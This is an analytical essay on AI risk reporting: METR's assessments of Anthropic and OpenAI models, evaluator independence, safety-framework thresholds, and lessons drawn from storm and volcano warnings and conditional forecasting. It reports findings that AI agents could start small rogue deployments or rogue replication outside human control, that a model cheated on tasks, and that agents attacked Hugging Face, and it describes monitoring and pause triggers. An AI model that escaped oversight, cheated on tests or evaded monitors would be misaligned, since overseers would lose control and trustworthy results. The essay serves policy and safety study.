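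Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full report, and he endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. A few legislators with technical advisers could then check METR's reasoning in confidence, without publishing the full report for competitors to use. The public would still have to trust someone's judgment, but not only METR's and Anthropic's.

Six weeks before the assessment came out, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that this kind of trust is a poor foundation for safety standards. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" developers' claims, because companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to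 escape human control. A financial auditor can give a one-line opinion because readers know the accounting rules behind it, but AI evaluation has no such rules, so readers need to see more of the evidence.

### METR's independence

Readers who have to rely on METR's judgment also need to know what might influence it. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for risk assessments. But it does accept access to models and free tokens (in effect, computing credit) from the companies it assesses, and could not do most of this work without that support.

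In its Frontier Risk Report, METR gave an unusually frank account of the other pressures. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let it test their best internal models and had shared confidential information about how they monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one that would be very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. Then it listed the ways in which the project fell short of real accountability:

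- Any company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information.
- METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
- METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its working relationships with the companies.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.
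- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Letting companies withdraw quietly could bias a series of reports. If companies that expect a bad result drop out and those that expect a good one stay, the published assessments will make the industry look better than it is, even if each one is accurate. Readers would need to know how many companies started, but a promise of confidentiality prevents METR from telling them.

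METR stands by its conclusions despite all this. A reader who commented under its summary was harsher, writing, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That reasonably described an arrangement in which a company could end its participation without public consequences.

The terms have since changed, at least on paper. On 14 October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced new terms the next day. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of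 the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require "narrowly defined" redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

Anthropic plans two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

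McCandlish says the assessment of research speed was not part of this arrangement, so its heavy redactions are not a fair test of the new terms. The first fair test will be METR's first report as a resident evaluator. If Anthropic again removes most of the key evidence from that report, the right to question redactions will have changed little for the public.

### Different data, inferences and definitions

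A useful statement of disagreement separates three causes. The two sides may have different data, draw different inferences from the same data, or use a word to mean different things. "METR disagrees with Anthropic" could describe almost any of these disputes, although different steps would resolve them.

The estimates of Anthropic's speed-up, 1.7 and 1.9, differed because METR's data included new models that the earlier estimate had left out. Anyone who accepted the method would have changed the number in the same way. A disagreement like this should disappear once both sides have the same information. If confidentiality prevents that, the report should at least identify what only one side saw.

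In May, METR and Anthropic disagreed about what to infer from the same survey, which METR thought supported much less than Anthropic claimed. More answers to the same questionnaire would not have settled this, because METR also objected to the questions. It would help if each side named the result that would change its mind. METR had asked for something close to this in October 2025, when it recommended that Anthropic specify which pieces of evidence were critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if they were wrong.

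Disagreements over definitions can last the longest because both sides may be right. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff felt about four times as productive with Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers one straightforward reading of that claim, which is that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI tools if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The author thought a gain that large was very unlikely, and would have expected powerful AI much sooner if convinced of it. But staff who said "four times" may have meant only that they finished certain tasks four times as fast.

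Kwa's estimate similarly depends on a definition. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that the coding tools alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided that each line was as good as before and no wordier. If AI tends to write longer code for the same job, the amount of programming done per day rose less than eightfold.

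Some disagreements have more than one cause. Including every developer's models lowers METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. The two estimates use different data, but METR had both sets of scores, and the open question was which set gives a fairer picture of Anthropic's earlier progress. Sending METR more recent scores would not resolve that question, because it is a matter of inference. A better record of how Anthropic's models performed between 2023 and 2025, on tests that no developer had trained for, might resolve it.

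## Stating in advance what would change a warning

A disagreement is easier to settle when each side has said beforehand what observation would change its mind. Services that warn the public about storms and volcanoes do something similar when they publish the conditions for raising or lowering a warning. People can then prepare for the change and check afterwards whether the service followed its own rules.

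### Watches and warnings

The US National Weather Service calls a thunderstorm severe if it produces a tornado, gusts of at least 58 mph or hail at least an inch across. Severe thunderstorm watches and warnings both use this definition. A watch means that such storms could form over the next several hours, usually across many counties, and that people there should keep checking the forecast. A warning means that radar or a spotter has found a storm that is severe or about to become severe, and that people in the warned area should take shelter.

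Moving from a watch to a warning therefore means that the evidence is stronger, not that forecasters expect a worse storm. The US Geological Survey borrowed both words for its volcano alerts because emergency managers already knew them. But according to the Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Volcano alert-levels characterize conditions at U.S. volcanoes*, a Watch can also mean that an eruption has already started and poses only limited hazards. A resident who knows the word from storm forecasts could easily misread it.

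### Separating the chance of a storm from its strength

The Storm Prediction Center, the part of the Weather Service that forecasts severe thunderstorms, publishes the chance of a tornado within 25 miles of any point. Until this year it also hatched the map wherever the chance of a strong tornado (EF2 or above on a scale from 0 to 5) was at least 10%. This left out places where a tornado was unlikely but would probably be strong, because

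$$P(\text{strong tornado}) = P(\text{tornado}) \times P(\text{strong} \mid \text{tornado}).$$

If the chance of any tornado is 5%, the chance of a strong one can't reach 10%.

FOX Weather reported in *NOAA's Storm Prediction Center debuts revamp to severe weather outlooks this season* (2026) that on 3 March 2026, after more than four years of National Weather Service trials, forecasters began to publish a separate rating of how strong storms would be if they occurred. They assign one of three "conditional intensity" levels. Bunting (2026) announced the same change for wind and hail in *Service Change Notice 26-11*.

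Suppose one region has a 30% chance of a tornado, and a tenth of its tornadoes would be strong. Another has a 10% chance, but three-tenths of its tornadoes would be strong. Both have a 3% chance of a strong tornado. Weak tornadoes are more likely in the first region, so it could put repair crews on standby. The second will probably have no tornado, but residents should know where the nearest solid shelter is.

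The Center uses a published rule to combine the two factors into a risk category. The categories, from lowest to highest, are Marginal, Slight, Enhanced, Moderate and High. The table, from the Storm Prediction Center's *SPC Convective Outlooks*, shows part of the rule for tornadoes.

| Chance of a tornado | No intensity level | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Slight | Slight | Enhanced | not used |
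| 10% | Slight | Enhanced | Enhanced | Enhanced |
| 15% | Enhanced | Enhanced | Moderate | Moderate |
| 30% | Enhanced | Moderate | High | High |

An emergency manager whose county has a 15% chance of storms at level 1 can see that a change to level 2 would raise the category to Moderate. The manager would learn much less from the category alone, since "Enhanced" covers a 5% chance at level 2 and a 30% chance with no intensity level. Anthropic's rating of expected harm has the same weakness, because it combines likelihood and severity in one label.

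The Center also gives one of two reasons when it highlights no area four to eight days ahead. Forecasters write "potential too low" when severe storms look highly unlikely, and "predictability too low" when storms are possible but the forecasts vary too much to say where or whether they will occur. An AI evaluator who reports no sign of a dangerous ability could make the same distinction.

### The Mount Spurr notices of 2025

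Mount Spurr is a volcano about 75 miles west of Anchorage, Alaska. It erupted in 1953 and 1992 from a side vent called Crater Peak, sending ash as high as 65,000 feet. In October 2024, after months of small earthquakes and swelling ground, the Alaska Volcano Observatory raised its alert level from Normal to Advisory, the second of four levels.

In February, Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Information Statement* (2025) set out three scenarios for Mount Spurr. The magma could stall underground without an eruption, Crater Peak could erupt as it had before, or the summit could erupt. The observatory considered the first two equally likely and the third less likely. Live Science's *Earthquakes at massive Alaska volcano Mount Spurr ramp up again* reported this as "a 50-50 chance of an eruption", which is slightly too low. If the summit scenario had a 10% chance, for example, the other two would have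 45% each, and the chance of an eruption would be 55%.

The observatory's assessment changed five times over the next six months.

| Date | Main evidence | Stated likelihood of an eruption |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | About 125 earthquakes a week, ground still swelling | Crater Peak eruption and no eruption "equally likely" |
| 12 March | Sulfur dioxide up from under 50 to about 450 metric tons a day, new steam at Crater Peak | "likely, but not certain" within weeks or months |
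| 17 April | Fewer shallow earthquakes, slower swelling, no gas flights for four weeks | Lower than in March, outcome less certain |
| 28 May | No swelling since mid-March, magma stalled | Gradually declining |
| 29 July | Earthquakes and visible signs slowly decreasing | Low, but above background |
| 20 August | All signs declining | "extremely low" |

In March 2025, the Alaska Volcano Observatory judged an eruption of Mount Spurr likely and listed what to look for next (*Likelihood of Mount Spurr eruption in the next few weeks or months*, 2025). Before an eruption, it expected the earthquakes to change in rate and character, the ground to shake continuously, gas emissions to rise further, and snow and ice to melt. Such changes began about three weeks before the 1992 eruption. Decreases in earthquakes, gas and ground swelling would make an eruption less likely. The observatory also said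 the volcano could erupt with little or no further warning.

Readers therefore knew which observations would count in each direction. The observatory gave no values, such as a number of earthquakes per week, so the observations were indicators but not triggers. The observatory would raise the alert level if it judged that an eruption was likely within hours or days.

The alert level stayed at Advisory in March, although the likelihood of an eruption had risen. This was consistent with the condition in the notice, but the observatory's general definition of a Watch is escalating unrest with "increased potential of eruption, timeframe uncertain", and someone who knew only that definition could reasonably have expected a Watch on 12 March. When a specific trigger is stricter than the general definition of a level, the issuer should explain in the notice which one applies.

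The April notice, Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Spurr Information Statement April 17, 2025* (2025), is a good example of keeping likelihood and confidence separate. The observatory lowered the likelihood of an eruption because of the earthquakes and swelling. It separately said the outcome was less certain because bad weather had stopped its gas flights since 21 March. Satellites had detected no sulfur dioxide since 3 April, but the observatory thought clouds were the most likely reason and did not treat the gap as evidence that the gas had stopped. When the flights resumed on 24 April, the observatory found emissions similar to those in March, according to its timeline on the Wech (2025) page.

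The later evidence was mixed. The Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Information Statement* (2025) of 28 May reported that shallow earthquakes had returned to about 100 a week but that the ground had stopped swelling, and the observatory gave the second finding more weight. Its *Information Statement* (2025) of 29 July still described the volcano's unrest as elevated. The observatory returned the alert level to Normal only on 20 August, in its *Volcanic Activity Notice* (2025), after concluding that the magma had stopped rising.

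Spurr didn't erupt, but this doesn't show that the March assessment was wrong. If "likely" meant 65%, about one in three such assessments should end without an eruption. To check whether its use of the word is well calibrated, the observatory would have to give the word a number and then compare that number with a record of outcomes at many volcanoes.

### Choosing indicators by conditional probability

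In March, the observatory noted that gas levels like Spurr's had come before eruptions elsewhere, such as at Redoubt Volcano in 2009. In April, it added that Spurr had given off similar amounts of carbon dioxide in 2004 without erupting. Both facts matter equally to a forecast. If high gas levels came before 80% of eruptions but also appeared in 40% of the cases where magma stalls, seeing them would double the odds of an eruption and raise a forecast of 50% to about 67%. If they appeared in 80% of both, the forecast would stay at 50%.

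To choose an indicator, a forecaster can estimate how likely it is to appear and what the forecast would be in each case. Take an event with a 10% chance of happening. An indicator has a 20% chance of appearing, and would raise the forecast to 30% if it appeared and lower it to 5% if it didn't. These numbers are coherent only if the two later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, average to the present one:

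$$0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10.$$

A forecaster's estimates with and without an indicator, weighted by the chance of each case, should average to the current forecast. For example, a forecaster might give an indicator a 20% chance of appearing, and forecast 30% if it appears and 5% if it doesn't. These average to 10%, which should match the current forecast. If the forecaster had said 8% instead of 5%, the average would be 12.4%, and they would need to revise at least one of the estimates. The rule also limits how much an indicator can raise a forecast. An indicator with a 20% chance of appearing can't raise a 10% forecast above 50%, because 20% of 50% is already 10%.

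A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not). Lower is better. For a well-calibrated forecast *p*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for a forecast of 10%. If the forecaster waits to see whether the indicator appears, the expected score is

$$0.2 \times (0.30 \times 0.70) + 0.8 \times (0.05 \times 0.95) = 0.042 + 0.038 = 0.080.$$

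The indicator therefore cuts the expected error by 0.010, or about 11%.

An indicator that would change a forecast more may be less useful if it is unlikely to appear. One that would raise the forecast from 10% to 90%, but has only a 1% chance of appearing, would cut the expected error by about 0.0065, because it usually wouldn't appear and the forecast would then fall only to 9.2%.

An indicator's value also depends on whether it could change a decision. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 20%, the indicator in the example would change the decision, since 30% is above that threshold and 5% is below it. If the precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 2%, the decision is the same either way, and nobody needs to wait for the indicator.

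### Indicators of catastrophic risk from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this approach on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate forecasting record. Each interviewee estimated the risk, then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change the estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with the revised estimate at the end of each branch.

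The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with definite rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters rated the questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these ratings, along with others from colleagues standing in for experts, to help choose 13 questions for closer study. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of these. Eleven experts rated a few questions each.

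McCaslin and colleagues measured a question's value by how much of the uncertainty its answer would be expected to remove. With *q* the chance that the indicator appears, and *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>0</sub> the forecasts if it does and doesn't, this share can be written as

$$\frac{H(p) - \left[q\,H(p_1) + (1-q)\,H(p_0)\right]}{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

*H* is the entropy, which is zero when the forecast is certain and highest at 50%. The indicator in the worked example scores about 14%. The best ones in the study, by the superforecasters' average ratings, scored much lower:

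| Indicator | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections or other basic activities | 3.55% |
| High revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% |
| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting sites | 0.28% |

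On average, the interview questions that would be settled by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular questions from two forecasting sites. Those that would be settled later were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The second indicator in the table ranked first among the 2030 questions for both superforecasters and experts. One way to meet it is for AI systems in a country to prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The superforecasters thought this kind of event would make extinction about 13 times as likely, raising their average estimate from 0.25% to around 3%. The experts started at 16.8% and thought it would nearly double the risk.

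McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that these rankings are fragile. Several high scores depended on one person with a strong opinion, and for every question at least one person thought the answer would tell them little or nothing. To check the first round, the researchers had kept two randomly chosen questions from the bottom half. One of these, about AI systems making purchases on their own, came second among the experts' 2030 questions, so the quick ratings had been a poor guide to what experts would value.

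### Why the indicators settled so little

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics. The participants spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 reading, arguing and looking for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median worried participant put in 31 hours and the median skeptic 80.

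The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Several of the worried participants who lowered their estimates gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard, such as policymakers' new attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much the answer to each question would narrow the gap between a worried participant and a skeptic. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to reduce the gap for the median pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or roughly 5%.

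The arithmetic of coherent forecasts helps explain why this is so low. Suppose a worried forecaster starts at 20% and a skeptic at 2%, and both give an indicator a 10% chance of appearing.

| | Now | If it appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 20% | 38% | 18% |
| Skeptic | 2% | 11% | 1% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 18 | 27 | 17 |

The expected gap is 0.1 × 27 + 0.9 × 17, or 18 points, the same as it is now. Each person's expected future forecast equals their present one. So if both give the indicator the same probability of appearing, and neither result would make the skeptic the more worried of the two, they can't expect the result to bring them closer. They can expect to move closer only if they disagree about how likely the indicator is to appear. A question can therefore be very informative to both sides and still not settle their disagreement.

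The two groups were also uncertain about different things. The worried participants mainly wanted to know about alignment (whether AI systems pursue the aims people intend), while the skeptics wanted to see real demonstrations of harmful behavior or new lethal technologies. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were fairly similar, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the skeptics.

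The study was later published in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). In August 2024 the institute also opened four of its best indicators to public forecasts in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which may reduce reliance on eight people's opinions. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a later forum post, suggests that forecasters put their own probabilities into one another's breakdowns of a problem, rather than only comparing answers to a shared list of questions.

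None of this tests whether people will change their minds as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking that when their questions begin to resolve in 2030. Even then, the answers may not be clear. In May 2026, METR found that AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but not one that would be very hard to shut down. This finding is relevant to only part of the METR question. Someone who had promised only to "update if METR finds dangerous abilities" could argue that it counts or that it doesn't.

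### False alarms, missed events and late indicators

The indicator in the worked example would often mislead anyone who used it as an alarm. The event would happen in 100 of 1,000 similar cases. The indicator would appear in 200 cases, and the event would follow in only 60 of them, so 70% of the alarms would be false. The other 40 events would happen without an alarm. If every response were equally burdensome and responding to a real alarm fully prevented the harm, responding to every alarm would still be worthwhile whenever the harm was more than about 3.3 times as bad as the burden of one response.

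A stricter indicator would give fewer false alarms but miss more events. At Spurr, earthquake swarms in 1979, 1982 and 1989 and the longer unrest of 2004 to 2006 all ended without an eruption, so an observatory that evacuated people at the first unusual earthquakes would have done so repeatedly without need. Brooks (2025) describes the earlier signs as "misleading". Repeated false alarms can make people less willing to respond to the next warning. A service can limit this by using several warning levels and keeping the highest for rare cases. The Storm Prediction Center issues its lowest risk category on most days but its highest on only two or three days a year.

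An accurate indicator is useful only if it comes early enough for people to act. The National Hurricane Center issues a hurricane watch 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds, and a warning 36 hours before, because outdoor preparations become difficult once those winds arrive. The two highest-scoring AI indicators come much too late. By the time AI has caused large-scale deaths or kept millions of people from voting, much of the harm has already happened. These indicators scored well because such events would be strong evidence about extinction, and the measure doesn't account for how much time would be left to respond. METR had a similar concern when it asked Anthropic for evidence that would give earlier warning than the full automation of research.

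An indicator can also be impossible to observe when it is needed, as the gas at Spurr was for a month. In June the observatory installed a semi-permanent gas sensor on the rim of Crater Peak, so gas measurements no longer depended entirely on weather suitable for flying.

The delay before anyone notices an indicator uses up part of the warning time. Suppose an ability appears in AI models five months before criminals can use it. A developer tests for it every three months, needs a month to confirm the result and takes two months to build a safeguard. In the worst case, the safeguard is ready after six months, one month too late. Running the same test monthly would shorten the worst case to four months.

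## Thresholds and re-evaluation triggers in AI safety reports

A developer whose tests and safeguards are slow can compensate by acting before its models reach the dangerous level. Suppose a model would become dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, horizons double every four months, and the developer needs up to six months to notice a problem and build a safeguard. If *H* is the dangerous level, *t* the delay and *D* the doubling time, the developer has to act at

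$$\frac{H}{2^{t/D}} = \frac{40}{2^{6/4}} \approx 14 \text{ hours}.$$

If the doubling time fell to two months, the developer would have to act at 5 hours. An alert level that was safe last year may therefore be too high once progress speeds up.

### The parts of a trigger

Besides a trigger's indicator, value and response, readers who want to rely on it need to know its safety margin, how long a result below the value stays valid, and who decides. This invented rule has all six parts:

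> If a model completes a simulated 20-hour network attack in at least 3 of 10 attempts, the head of security will block cyber work for new users within a week. We think criminals would gain little from a model that succeeds less than 60% of the time. A result of fewer than 3 successes remains valid for three months, or until we change the model's training or tools.

The margin in this rule also allows for bad luck in the test. A model with a true success rate of 60% has only about a 1% chance of succeeding fewer than three times in ten attempts.

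Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in algorithms. If a developer retests its models each time effective compute grows fourfold, a sixfold buffer leaves a factor of 1.5 to spare. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine the right size.

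Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves a safety margin by setting an "alert threshold" below the dangerous level. A model reaches this threshold when its scores on early-warning tests suggest that it could reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one level of dangerous cyber capability, but not the level itself.

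OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each kind of risk. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs strong safeguards before release. One rated Critical could open up new routes, and needs those safeguards during development as well.

The table compares one trigger from each company. Anthropic's is its threshold for dramatically faster AI research.

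| Part | Google DeepMind: alert threshold | OpenAI: Critical cyber level | Anthropic: research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Scores on early-warning tests | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws, or carrying out new kinds of attack, without human help | Pace of improvement in AI capabilities overall |
| Value | Set for each test | "Many" well-protected critical systems | Double the earlier pace |
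| Margin | Alert comes before the dangerous level | OpenAI acts when it cannot rule the level out | A doubling that Anthropic only expects also counts |
| How long a finding holds | Until the next tests | No period given in the 2026 announcements | Until the next risk report, or sooner if a much riskier model appears |
| Response | A response plan | Stronger safeguards in development and before release | Company plans, with a duty to delay only in some competitive situations |
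| Who decides | Internal safety councils | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

Only Anthropic's trigger has a single number for its value, and that number applies to something very hard to measure.

### A low-risk finding with conditions

In November 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and reported a conclusion that applied only until a set date. METR looked at two developments that it thought could lead to AI taking power from humans: AI making AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and "rogue replication", in which AI systems obtain and defend the resources to run without people.

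METR found the risk from both to be low. The model's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes (interval 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes), in line with the trend from GPT-5.

Both dangers could arise inside a company before it releases anything, so METR also estimated what OpenAI might develop over the next six months. It resampled its data many times, each time calculating a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It then extended the trend, assuming OpenAI might have had an equally capable model internally 60 days earlier. The worst case, the 97.5th percentile of the results, was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. METR believed most other ways of extending the trend would give an upper limit below 20 hours.

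It considered even 20 hours too low for either danger. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do nearly all the engineering with little supervision. If checking and correcting the AI's code takes more than a tenth of the time writing it by hand would have taken, the speed-up is less than tenfold, however fast the AI works.

The finding depended on several conditions:

- OpenAI would make no exceptional breakthrough in algorithms and no unusually large increase in computing power.
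- It would not make major changes to its models' design or to what they could access.
- Its assurances to METR were true. For example, OpenAI said that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements.

METR also excluded misuse, biological weapons and sabotage within AI companies from the assessment. Summarizing it as "METR found the model low-risk" would omit most of the finding.

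The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for conditions like these, and METR stated them more clearly than most reports do. But METR didn't say how large a jump would count as a break in the trend, what horizon would be dangerous, or how probable a break was. The "very low" risk METR reported applied only if the trend held. If the chance of a break were 10%, and the risk of catastrophe after a break were 5%, that alone would add 0.5 percentage points to the overall risk.

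An earlier version of the method, which METR used for GPT-5, had a more basic flaw. It limited the forecast to "incremental" development, defined as an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. A larger jump would have fallen outside that definition, so it could not have shown the forecast to be wrong. METR acknowledged the circularity and switched to forecasts that cover a period of months.

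### The projection and the horizons of 2026

METR later measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that spring. The first is below METR's worst-case figure for April, 13 hours 25 minutes, and the second is above it, though the lower bound doesn't show whether Mythos Preview passed 20 hours. METR was projecting OpenAI's progress and both models are Anthropic's, so these measurements don't refute the projection, but it would have been wrong within six months as a forecast for the whole industry.

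The best OpenAI model for comparison is GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June. METR's method assumes that OpenAI had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, in April. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, which is within the projection, but 71 hours when METR excluded the cheating attempts, which is far outside it. The comparison is approximate because METR had expanded its set of tasks in the meantime.

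In November 2025, METR checked whether counting cheats as successes would change its results. Doing so raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon only to about 3 hours 50 minutes, so METR reasonably concluded that the scoring rule didn't matter. Seven months later, the rule did matter for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators who rely on an earlier finding should therefore repeat its robustness checks as well as its main test.

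METR's conclusion could still be right, because it depended on how far AI was from a tenfold speed-up or rogue replication, not on the 13-hour projection. A sentence such as "We will repeat this assessment if any OpenAI model exceeds 13 hours before April" would have made the projection a trigger. METR said only that it hoped to work with developers on ways to detect breaks in the trend early.

### Findings that cover later models

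In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic tied its finding to the type of model instead of a date. It argued that the low risk it found for Claude Opus 4 would also apply to future models within a stated "scope of applicability". METR agreed, and accepted that Claude Opus 4.1 fell within that scope.

With this approach, a developer that makes small improvements every few weeks doesn't have to write a new argument each time. The finding also doesn't need an arbitrary expiry date, because it stays valid until something important changes and doesn't cover a much stronger model, even one that arrives the next week.

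Its weakness is that someone has to judge whether a new model is similar enough. METR based its judgment about Opus 4.1 partly on redacted information, so the public could not fully check that judgment. METR also asked for a more exact description of the tasks on which Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning, for example by giving their length. Anthropic could then have tested later models against that length.

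Anthropic's current policy turns the same idea into a rule. The company must publish a new analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, regardless of how long the model has been in use.

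### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

OpenAI acted on its Critical cyber threshold before it was sure that Astra had reached it.

| Date (2026) | OpenAI's position on Astra | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Pauses internal Astra work that does not meet stricter security rules, and monitors every use of Astra as an agent |
| 18 August | May meet Critical | Keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
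| 1 September | Meets Critical | Limits advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first |

Within OpenAI, "cannot rule out" worked like an alert threshold. The company reached that conclusion on the night of 6 August and announced it the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework requires.

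OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, but not because of the threshold. Its September account attributes the pause to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety requirements in place and four days before announcing the Critical designation. By then, the main remaining question was who could use the model.

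OpenAI's evidence for the designation came from several tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also took control of a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system, starting from an ordinary user account.

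These results are strong evidence that Astra was very capable, but they don't show exactly where the threshold lies. The Critical threshold requires working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described attacks on two, a browser and an operating system, though it may have tested others. OpenAI erred on the side of caution, so the vague wording did little harm here, but another company could report the same results and say that two systems are not "many".

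OpenAI warned that its safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a much more exact trigger. When an automated monitor finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Most developers' thresholds, by contrast, leave the decision open when staff are uncertain. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

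### Whether Anthropic's research had sped up enough

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which by its own account they are not close to doing. Or AI might bring about a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The July 2026 edition of the policy sets out what that means:

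- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.
- The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

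"Double" means two years' progress in one, which is much more than making researchers twice as productive. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. If computing power still tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, as much as it normally does in three years.

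METR's November assessment put Anthropic's progress at about 1.9 times its earlier pace. The next day, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, and was again giving her own opinion, not METR's.

Her reading is reasonable, but it depends on the baseline. METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended period of progress. For example, if Anthropic's models had gained 10 points a year on average but 12 during their fastest period, a new pace of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the fastest pace. Anthropic had also been fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 came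 from causes other than AI. If that faster period belongs in the baseline, the threshold is even higher.

The word "expect" works in the other direction. Anthropic could find that it had met the threshold before any measurement showed a doubling, and a few days later it did. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the changes in the documents that Anthropic filed for its stock market listing:

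| Date (2026) | Statement |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
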